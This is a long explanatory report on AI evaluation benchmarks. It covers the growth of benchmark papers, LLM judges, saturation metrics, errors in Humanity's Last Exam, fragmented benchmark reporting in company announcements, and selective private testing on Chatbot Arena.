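| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8.0 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2 |

In 2024 the benchmark track grew much faster than the main track, but in 2025 it grew by only 10 percent while the main track grew by 38 percent. Wang's full-year count still almost doubled in 2025, from 2,735 to 5,277. That year NeurIPS introduced stricter rules on where authors must store their data and how they must describe it. The extra work may have led some authors to submit elsewhere without reducing the number of benchmarks they wrote, though nobody has tested this.

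Of the papers the track accepted in 2025, 84 percent introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or other evaluation, so only a small minority could have been devoted entirely to checking or criticising existing tests.

### How models made tests cheaper to write and mark

Writing the questions and marking the answers are two of the most tedious jobs in building a benchmark. If a person needs 15 minutes to write a question, 1,000 questions take 250 hours. If a language model drafts them and the person spends three minutes checking each one, that falls to 50 hours. Marking 20,000 free-text answers at a minute each takes another 333 hours. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, can mark them for the price of the tokens.

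These times are illustrative. Wang measured how common both practices have become, but not their costs. In 2022, 15.6 percent of the papers used model-generated material, and he found none that used an LLM judge. By 2025, 52.5 percent used model-generated material and 35.9 percent used an LLM judge. Direct scoring by people fell from 9.8 percent of papers in early 2024 to 4.7 percent in early 2026.

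Few of these benchmarks are fully automatic. Of the 3,272 papers that used both generated material and an LLM judge, 77.3 percent also used material written by people or recorded from the real world, and 61.7 percent used another scoring method alongside the judge. For example, a benchmark can check some tasks with a program and use the judge only for open-ended ones.

Automation also explains only part of the recent growth. The share of papers with generated material has stayed near one half since 2024, so papers without it have multiplied almost as fast as papers with it. Wang's figures imply that the number of papers using neither generated material nor an LLM judge rose from about 700 in early 2024 to about 1,930 in early 2026. That is 2.8 times as many, compared with 3.4 times for all papers. Models may have saved these authors time in ways the count does not include, such as writing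 code or drafting the paper.

LLM judges are cheap, but they can mark poorly. CounselBench found that they overrated answers about mental health and missed dangers that human experts noticed. Wang cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. He also suggests that if models write and mark the questions, researchers may favour skills that models can easily write about and mark, whether or not those skills matter most. His data cannot show whether this is happening.

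### Do incentives explain the growth?

A benchmark takes few resources to build, carries less risk than a new method, and counts as a full publication. These are good reasons to expect more benchmark papers, but other causes would produce the same increase.

The simplest explanation for the increase in benchmark papers is that AI research as a whole has grown, but that seems to account for only part of it. NeurIPS accepted 4,035 main-track papers in 2024, according to Paper Copilot, and 7,896 in 2026, according to Sokolov and Kogan. If the benchmark papers in Wang's count had increased at the same rate, he would have found about 3,300 in early 2026 instead of 5,734. In the conference study, the annual total of papers rose by only 7 percent between 2022 and the partial data for 2025, but the shares that Xue and colleagues report imply that benchmark papers increased from about 1,700 to 3,300.

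General growth therefore accounts for only part of the rise. But the comparison with NeurIPS is imperfect, because Wang counted only tests of language models and related systems. Research on these systems has grown faster than AI research in general, so it would be fairer to compare Wang's count with the number of all papers about them.

New uses of AI probably explain much of the increase. Papers that test agents rose from 152 in early 2024 to 1,624 in early 2026, accounting for just over a third of the total increase. Over the same period, papers with finance and business tests rose from 102 to 667, and those with cybersecurity tests from 51 to 388. A bank that wants an agent to process invoices cannot learn much from a test that uses film reviews. But the number of papers that did not test agents also grew, by a factor of 2.7. Even papers with tests of language and communication, one of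 the oldest subjects in the field, nearly doubled, from 334 to 647.

Some of the new tests in older subjects may replace benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. The number of tests of mathematics and formal reasoning, for instance, rose from 210 to 528. Wang did not record why authors thought a new test was necessary, so his data cannot distinguish replacements from additions.

The shortage of computing power in universities is one reason the incentive exists, so it is harder to treat as a rival explanation. Xue and colleagues found that the computing used in AI papers has risen substantially, especially in work on generative models and agents. A university group that cannot afford to train a competitive model can still pay to test one. But it could also work on model compression or interpretability, which examines how models work internally. Xue and colleagues also list both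 as fields that produce many papers with little computing. A better test would be whether the gap between the share of benchmark papers from universities and the share from companies widened as training became more expensive.

Xue and colleagues attribute the growth to the rise of language models and to researchers' interest in standard tests of qualities such as fairness, ethics and robustness. This is their interpretation, and they did not ask benchmark authors.

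There is little evidence about motives. NeurIPS surveyed 851 authors from the 2025 track, but the published results cover data storage, documentation and reviewing, not why people built their datasets. About a quarter said the quality of reviewing needed to improve, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than real-world usefulness. These complaints are some evidence of what authors thought was rewarded, but not of whether the rewards changed what they chose to work on.

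The history of the NeurIPS track is the closest thing to an experiment on whether publication rewards influence what researchers write. NeurIPS created the track in 2021, and submissions roughly doubled every year until 2024, as one would expect if rewards do have an influence. But some of those papers would otherwise have gone to other conferences, and the growing popularity of chatbots in the same years may also have increased submissions. Publication may also be only one of a researcher's motives, since someone who builds a medical benchmark may believe that hospitals need it and also know that it will make a paper.

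### NeurIPS changes what it asks for

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) describes evaluation as a scientific subject in its own right and benchmarks as only one part of it. The track now explicitly welcomes papers that criticise existing tests, repeat earlier evaluations or report negative results. Authors can study, for example, whether two ways of testing the same models lead to different conclusions. A submission does not have to introduce a model or "beat a baseline".

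Researchers who submit a new benchmark face more demands. The organisers welcome new benchmarks when they are "scientifically justified", and reviewers must ask whether the results would change how the field measures progress. Besides presenting the data, researchers must state which claims about AI systems it can support, on what assumptions and within what limits. For the logarithmic charts, this would mean explaining whether 38 percent is evidence about a particular type of axis or about chart reading in general.

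The NeurIPS call for papers also requires benchmark suites to be submitted with working code, and new datasets to be permanently hosted and described in a standard machine-readable format. Reviewers normally do not know who wrote the paper, which makes it harder for a famous laboratory to win acceptance on reputation.

Dropping the requirement to beat a baseline matters less for people who build new benchmarks than it may seem, because they never had an earlier score to beat. It matters more for someone who wants to spend a year finding out whether an existing benchmark works. That person can now submit to the same track, for the same credit, as someone who builds a new one. But an author can still earn credit for originality by covering a new domain or task, so choosing a narrow skill is still an advantage.

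NeurIPS sent authors its decisions on September 24, 2026. Sokolov and Kogan's count of 7,896 papers covers only the main track, so it cannot show how the new rules affected this track. The most informative figure would be the share of accepted papers that introduce a new dataset. If that share stays near 84 percent, the invitation to examine old tests will have had little effect on what the conference publishes.

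## How benchmarks wear out and are replaced

Some new benchmarks replace old ones that have reached saturation, meaning that their scores no longer distinguish between the best systems. Researchers who still want to compare those systems need a harder test.

A successful benchmark usually starts with questions that current systems mostly get wrong. Scores rise quickly until the leading systems are all close to the maximum, and a harder benchmark replaces it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. By August 2025, at least one model had scored 80 percent or more on 27 of them. Fifteen of the other 25 had come out that year, and eight had come out in 2024. Companies tended to report results on a benchmark less often, or stop reporting them, once their models did well on it.

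ImageNet went through this cycle in seven years. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says the cycle now takes months, and advises authors to design benchmarks on which the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent when the benchmark launches.

A fixed threshold of 80 percent is only a rough sign of saturation. On a large test, scores of 82 and 95 percent clearly separate two systems, while on another test all the leading systems may be stuck at 60 percent.

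### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has gone through most of this cycle in under two years. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) says HLE was built because models were already scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, the 57-subject exam.

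For the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers asked academics for the hardest questions they could write. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to Scale Labs. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with even one question in the benchmark could also become a co-author of the paper, which *Nature* published in January 2026.

Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that leading models got wrong went on to human reviewers. The low scores at launch were therefore partly a result of this selection.

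When HLE came out in early 2025, the models tested answered fewer than 10 percent of its questions correctly, according to Scale AI. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models of early 2025 could not. According to a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with web search and code execution. If tools help Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, they explain only a small part of the rise since launch.

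A model with web search may find answers to HLE questions, since the questions are online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked sites known to discuss the benchmark, used another model to check the transcripts, and marked answers taken from such sites as wrong. These precautions do not cover answers that a model saw in training. The organisers keep a private set of questions that could reveal such contamination, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

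HLE still separates some of the leading models. The four models with an HLE score on Anthropic's page range from 57.2 to 74.2 percent, though three are Anthropic's own. On Scale Labs' leaderboard in late 2026, the top model has 54.8 percent and the next five have between 44.3 and 46.5. Scale Labs ranks one model below another only if their margins of error do not overlap, so these five share second place.

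The organisers have prepared two successors. They keep correcting the first, HLE-Rolling, and have replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. They intend researchers to switch to it once models reach the original test's noise ceiling, the point at which its errors hide further improvement. For example, if 5 percent of the official answers were wrong, a perfect system would score about 95 percent, and a system that scored much higher would probably have memorised the mistakes.

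HLE-Diamond, the second successor, has 1,000 refined questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, warns in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that its HLE-Diamond and HLE scores are not directly comparable. In October 2026, it reported a score of 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, so HLE-Diamond did not push scores back towards zero. Refining the questions should make scores more trustworthy, but it has left limited room for improvement.

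### A formula for saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close for a statistical test to distinguish and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are that close but not near the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition doesn't include human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

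Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. If m is the effective number of questions, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is

SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is

S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the expected noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

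Ordinarily, m would be the number of questions, n. Akhtar and colleagues instead use its square root, n^0.5, so a test with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth scores 88 percent on a test with 500 questions. The standard error is then about 0.090, so R is 0.45 and S is 0.82, which is high saturation. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the standard error is 0.042, R is 0.94 and S is 0.41, which is only moderate. Other choices of m give very different results:

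| Effective number of questions | S with 500 questions | S with 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores test size) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| √n | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| n (ordinary standard error) | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the ordinary standard error, a four-point lead on 500 questions is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. The same two scores can therefore count as a real difference or as high saturation.

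Akhtar and colleagues examined this problem in the version of the paper published at ICML, another major machine-learning conference. When they replaced √n with n, their 60 benchmarks stayed in much the same order from most to least saturated, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. But only 11 of the 60 (18.3 percent) stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have worn out.

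The index also leaves out the second condition in the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, however low its score. On a new 500-question test, S would be 0.93 even if the top five models scored between 1 and 2 percent.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports that Ofir Press, the creator of the software benchmark SWE-bench, goes further than the advice to launch benchmarks at very low scores. He suggests questions so hard that models three times better than today's would still score zero. Such a test may last for years, but it cannot rank models until some of them begin to solve it.

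### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues began with text-based tests that major developers had used in at least five reports, then added others to cover missing types, such as multilingual tests. Of the resulting 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, with 14 of those rated very high. These figures depend on the choice of √n. They also describe mainly popular tests, so they are not an estimate of how many benchmarks overall have worn out.

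Of the tests more than five years old, 54.5 percent were saturated, compared with 42.9 percent of those released in the past two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues analysed several properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, which always gives a longer test a lower index for the same scores.

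Keeping test data private did not visibly protect benchmarks from saturation, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a benefit. Even if privacy cut the true saturation rate from 50 to 25 percent, three or more of eight private benchmarks would still be saturated about a third of the time. Privacy also makes it harder to inflate a model's score by training it on the answers, but it does not stop models from improving at the task.

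Tests written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowd workers, even at similar ages. The crowdsourced tests were older on average, which explains some of the overall difference. A few expert-written tests, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still distinguished between the best models after long use. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between tests with free-text answers and multiple-choice tests.

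The study does not establish why scores converge. Models may have mastered the task, learned leaked answers or adapted to a familiar format. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task. Scores can also level off because the test is faulty. The researchers cite OpenAI, which reported that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions.

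### Benchmarks that researchers abandon

A benchmark can also fall out of use before anyone has solved it. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why a record may stop rising: the technology stops improving, researchers lose interest, or scores reach the ceiling.

Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 vision and language benchmarks listed on Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Only 1,935, or 51 percent, had results from three or more dates. About 17 percent, or 654, had at least five successive records spread over a year or more, which was the minimum for tracing progress.

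Some of those 654 benchmarks used several metrics, so Ott and colleagues classified 1,079 curves. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed nearly flat before a sudden jump. The jumps are a reason not to retire a benchmark just because its record has stalled.

Papers With Code was incomplete. From a sample of papers, Ott and colleagues estimated that it contained about a third of published record scores, so some benchmarks that looked neglected had probably been used more than the data show. They still concluded that many benchmarks had not been widely used, though their data predate ChatGPT.

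Narrow datasets were more likely to be neglected. Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, all with first results in 2018. The popular datasets typically served two types of task and the others only one. But researchers sometimes adapt a popular dataset to new tasks, so popularity may have caused some of this breadth. Reputation may also have mattered, since half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the others. Seven of the popular datasets and none of the neglected ones had their own leaderboard.

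Saturation is a good reason to replace a benchmark only if researchers have used it heavily. When every leading model scores 98 percent on a popular test, researchers need a harder version. But if they abandoned a test after two papers, a new test of the same skill may also attract few users.

A lack of company-reported scores on a test is also weak evidence that the test has worn out. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The companies may have dropped these tests because of saturation, but they may also have wanted to save money or make their models look better. Indian models have their strongest results on these two tests, so their developers are left without a comparison to the leading models that would still have been informative.

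### Retirement and upkeep

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers plan from the start how to revise or retire a benchmark once the best systems' scores become statistically indistinguishable. They also want leaderboards to report margins of error, so readers can see when this has happened.

Companies that publish rankings already retire tests. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index and changed the selection repeatedly in 2026. In June, it moved to newer versions of three tests and removed another (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the test was saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also doubled the weight of private test data to 40 percent of the index, to make the results harder for developers to game.

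Another option is to keep a benchmark but remove the questions that models have solved. Artificial Analysis did this with CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. Seven leading models had solved 30 of the problems in all five attempts, so the index now uses only the other 40.

Removing solved problems from a benchmark widens the gaps between scores but adds little evidence about which model is better. Suppose two models solve all 30 easy problems, and one solves 24 of the 40 hard ones while the other solves 20. They score 77 and 71 percent on the full set, and 60 and 50 percent on the hard subset. The lead grows from about six points to ten, but it is still only four problems. Someone has to write new questions to learn more about the difference.

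Some benchmarks regularly receive new questions, mainly to limit contamination, but the available evidence does not show that this delays saturation. In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, LiveBench, which is updated this way, had a saturation index of 0.99, with the top five models within 1.1 points of one another at about 79 percent. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that is also updated, had an index of 0.77. With the ordinary standard error, the index falls to about 0.70 for LiveBench and almost zero for LiveCodeBench, so only LiveBench's index remains high under both settings.

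Two tests are too few to show whether renewal works, and these two might have saturated sooner without it. Researchers could learn more by freezing one copy of a benchmark, continually renewing another, and running the same models on both for several years. They can now do this with the original HLE and HLE-Rolling.

Every revision also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Artificial Analysis cut its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated and published questions, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A publisher can reduce the problem by running the same models on both versions for a while.

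Maintaining a benchmark takes work that may never lead to another paper. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ran a programme to find errors until March 2025. They removed faulty questions and others that a web search could answer, and added replacements from a reserve. The public set shrank from 2,700 questions to 2,500. Two organisations, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, were behind the benchmark and could support this work. A university group may have nobody to correct its benchmark once the students who built it graduate, and the remaining members can get more academic credit by publishing a new one.

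## Which benchmarks are used, and by whom

A new benchmark has little influence until other people report scores on it. For a test of language models, the most valuable users are the few companies whose new models make the news. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that peer-reviewed papers are no longer the main place where people learn which model is best. Companies now announce most record scores themselves in release announcements, which are blog posts and press releases that present a new model with a selection of its scores.

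If a large company reports its score on a narrow benchmark, such as a test of logarithmic charts, rivals have a reason to run the same test and journalists repeat the numbers. Without a company's attention, the test may have few users. Benchmark authors may therefore hope that a large company will use their test, but this is an inference, since Baack and colleagues studied announcements and did not ask benchmark authors about their hopes.

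### What companies reported in 2025

Baack and colleagues collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The announcements named 231 different benchmarks in total, but those for 27 of the models named none. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

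| Developers that used the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

Of the 146 benchmarks used by only one developer, 89 (38.5 percent of all benchmarks counted) appeared in a single release. The other 57 appeared in several of the same developer's releases. Readers can use these 57 to compare a developer's new model with its previous one, but not with a competitor's.

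The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8 percent of announcements. The tenth most common, a translated version of MMLU, appeared in 24.5 percent, and the fifteenth in 16.0 percent. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22 percent of the time, and both include the fifteenth test less than 3 percent of the time. Developers watch one another, so the real overlap is probably larger. Still, testing is clearly fragmented, with many benchmarks in use but too few shared for results to be compared.

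Different groups of developers also prefer different benchmarks. Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of the number of developers and the number of releases that used them, to keep companies with many releases from dominating the ranking. A benchmark that nine developers used in 16 releases would score √(9 × 16) = 12. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, which combines college-level questions with images, ranked second and thirtieth, respectively. LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed ones.

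Even when companies use the same benchmark, they may categorize it differently. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes filed it under "text". A reader who compared two companies' reasoning scores could therefore be comparing a programming test with a science exam.

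Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. The study's counts show that comparison is difficult, but are weaker evidence about why. The study covers models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and text models can't be tested on video generation. Some of the benchmarks used by only one company may suit an unusual product.

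The data also cover only one year, so they cannot show whether fragmentation is growing. They leave out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. This omission matters most for safety, because companies usually report tests for bias, harm and resistance to attack in model cards, and none of the 231 benchmarks tested for these. One researcher did most of the work of classifying what each benchmark measures, and the other two reviewed those decisions.

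### How tests multiply while use concentrates

An earlier study, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), found that research within most task communities was concentrating on fewer datasets, which seems to be the opposite of fragmentation. The study used records from Papers With Code to examine dataset use between 2015 and 2020, and divided the field into 133 communities, each working on one broad task, such as image generation.

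They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community has n datasets, dataset i has xᵢ uses, and the average is x̄, the coefficient is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all datasets have the same number of uses and approaches 1 when a single dataset has nearly all of them. Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1) to correct for small communities. By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60. Using a statistical model that adjusted for the size and age of communities, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

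This can happen while the number of tests grows. In an invented example, a community starts with four equally popular tests. The next year it produces twice as many results and 16 new tests, each with one user.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Established tests | 4, with 25 uses each | 4, with 46 uses each |
| New tests | none | 16, with 1 use each |
| Tests used only once | 0% | 80% |
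| Uses that go to the established four | 100% | 92% |
| Corrected Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.76 |

Baack and colleagues found that 80 percent of tests have a single user. In the same community, four tests dominate total use. The 2025 announcements show a similar pattern, with 17 benchmarks each used by at least six developers and a long tail of others used by fewer.

The example also shows a weakness of the Gini coefficient. The coefficient jumped because the new tests attracted so few users, even though each established test's share of the uses fell from 25 to 23 percent. A rising coefficient can therefore mean that researchers are creating tests that few people adopt, even if no one has given up a less popular test for a famous one.

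Koch and colleagues found signs of an imbalance between the datasets made for a task and the datasets that papers on that task use. In the median community, 62.5 percent of the datasets in use were made for its own task. Yet in at least half of the communities, 57.8 percent or more of the papers that used datasets borrowed them from other tasks. Only 7.49 percent of image generation papers evaluated their systems on a dataset designed for that task. The neglected benchmarks that Ott and colleagues later counted on the same website fit this pattern.

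Researchers have good reasons to use the same few benchmarks. A new benchmark has no earlier results to compare with, and people learn how good a benchmark is by using it. Building some datasets also takes money or private records that few institutions have. But if everyone reports results on the same benchmarks as everyone else, a better one can go unused simply because it came later. Koch and colleagues warned in 2021, as the NeurIPS track for datasets was starting, that rewarding people for making more datasets might not be enough to diversify the ones researchers use.

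Language processing was a partial exception. The median language community took less than 27.4 percent of its datasets from other tasks, compared with at least 71.9 percent in computer vision. Of the datasets the median language community used, 76.0 percent were its own. Concentration also rose more slowly in language processing. Koch and colleagues tentatively suggest that language communities, which were larger, may have been coherent enough to produce and support their own tests, and that language data may be easier to find and label than images.

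The difference in concentration depends partly on the method. Concentration in language processing rose slowly in some versions of the statistical model and not at all in others. When Koch and colleagues included smaller communities, the difference from other fields was no longer statistically significant. The figures on borrowing were more robust to these changes.

If the second explanation is right, it may also apply to the recent wave of language-model benchmarks, because AI-written questions and LLM judges have made text-based tests even cheaper to make. But comparing the numbers from the 2021 and 2026 studies cannot show that the field moved from concentration to fragmentation, because the 2021 study counted research papers and the 2026 study counted company announcements.

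### Who makes the tests that count

Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses that Koch and colleagues recorded. Under a looser definition of use, nine institutions accounted for more than half, including Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft and Google. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its last-named author, who is usually the senior one in this field, so their method understates the contribution of partners at other institutions.

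In the 2025 announcements, companies were the largest source of benchmark authors.

| Authors' affiliation | All highlighted benchmarks | Those published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Academia | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Non-profit organisations | 10.1% | 6.8% |

Industry's share of the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted was 52.3 percent overall and 64.5 percent among those from 2025. Chinese developers showed no such shift away from universities. The academic share of the benchmarks they chose was 42.8 percent overall and 45.4 percent among the newest.

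These percentages cannot establish a trend in benchmark writing as a whole, because the sample includes only those older tests that companies still reported in 2025, and university tests may stay in use longer than company tests. The percentages do show that an academic author who wants a company's attention competes with many benchmark authors inside the companies.

When announcing models, some companies highlight results on benchmarks they created, alone or with others. Baack and colleagues found 36 such benchmarks, ten of them involving OpenAI. Just over half of the 36 came out in 2025. That works out to about 29 percent of the highlighted benchmarks from that year, compared with about 10 percent of the older ones. Part of the gap may arise because companies promote their own benchmarks at launch and drop them a year later.

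A company may build a test for good reasons, such as to measure a new ability that no existing benchmark covers. It also knows the test better than its rivals do, and it can decide whether to publish the test after seeing the scores.

A company can gain a similar advantage by funding a benchmark, even if none of its employees is an author. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for the work, but the two organisations did not disclose this until OpenAI had announced its o3 model and promoted it partly on its FrontierMath score. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft do not show that it broke this promise, but they object that outsiders had no way to check and at first did not know about the funding.

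### Errors did not stop Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI-aided literature searches, and afterwards released a smaller set of questions that it had checked. The exam's organisers later ran their own check and put the figure at about 18 percent.

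Weak checking partly explains the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The exam's selection method probably raised the share of questions with faulty answers, because it kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A model that correctly answers a question with a faulty answer key is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. If, for illustration, 5 percent of the 70,000 submissions had faulty answers, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would have passed, and they would have made up about 27 percent of the 13,000 that went on to human reviewers.

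Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the filter also gives any new model an artificial lead over the original five, because the organisers keep only questions that those five failed. They compare this to testing two equally good models only on questions that the first can answer and the second cannot. An announcement that compares a new model's score with that of one of the original five will therefore exaggerate the improvement.

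Baack and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse review. They take this as a sign that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity. The timing makes the figure less striking. The exam came out early in the year, so the months after the review made up a little under half of the time companies had to mention it, and new benchmarks usually gain users as they become known. The review did not stop companies from adopting the exam, but it is impossible to tell whether it slowed them down without knowing how many would have used the exam otherwise.

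Continuing to use the exam was also less careless than a 29 percent error rate suggests, because chemistry, biology and medicine account for only about 18 percent of its questions. If 29 percent of those were faulty and all the rest were sound, errors would affect about 5 percent of the whole exam. That matters little until scores approach the exam's noise ceiling. In 2025, the errors mattered most to readers who wanted to know how well models understood chemistry or biology.

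### Choosing the best of many attempts on Chatbot Arena

Companies can choose which of their models to show even when they cannot choose the questions used to test them. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site has no fixed set of questions, but companies cite its leaderboard as they would a benchmark score.

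The Arena's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a positive strength π and assumes that system i beats system j with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site converts these strengths into points on a scale like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their direct contests, excluding ties, and a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53 percent.

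Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million of these contests. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model on the Arena under false names before release, and that the scores of unreleased versions stayed private. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's image leaderboard. Google tested ten. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by university laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they say that its experience there prompted the study.

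The advantage comes from luck, just as the record did among the 20 equally good teams, but here all the entries belong to one company. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value.

To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

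The paper also describes a simulation, but its result is hard to use because it is reported inconsistently. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, a number that Singh and colleagues had picked themselves. The difference between the two figures supports this objection. LMArena estimated that a company that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted on the released model. It added that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the leaderboard did not show that either was better.

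The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than about its importance. A gain of 11 points raises a model's expected share of wins from 50 to about 51.6 percent, which no user would notice. But a gain of 17 points was enough to move one model past four others, and announcements report the rank. New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a model collects as many votes after release as before, about half of the original overestimate remains, and by then the news stories about its launch have appeared.

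Only part of a company's gain comes from luck, also. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in visitors' preferences. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is true if visitors' votes represent what users need. Singh and colleagues doubt this because the site attracts many software developers and its requests lean towards puzzles and mathematics.

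"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how far a model can adapt to the Arena by comparing three versions of it, trained with 0, 30 or 70 percent of their examples taken from Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, the win rate against a Meta model rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 percent. Scores on MMLU did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent). LMArena replied that an LLM, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment did not measure a gain on the Arena itself. The result does show that training on one kind of request can double a model's score on similar requests without improving its score on a broader test.

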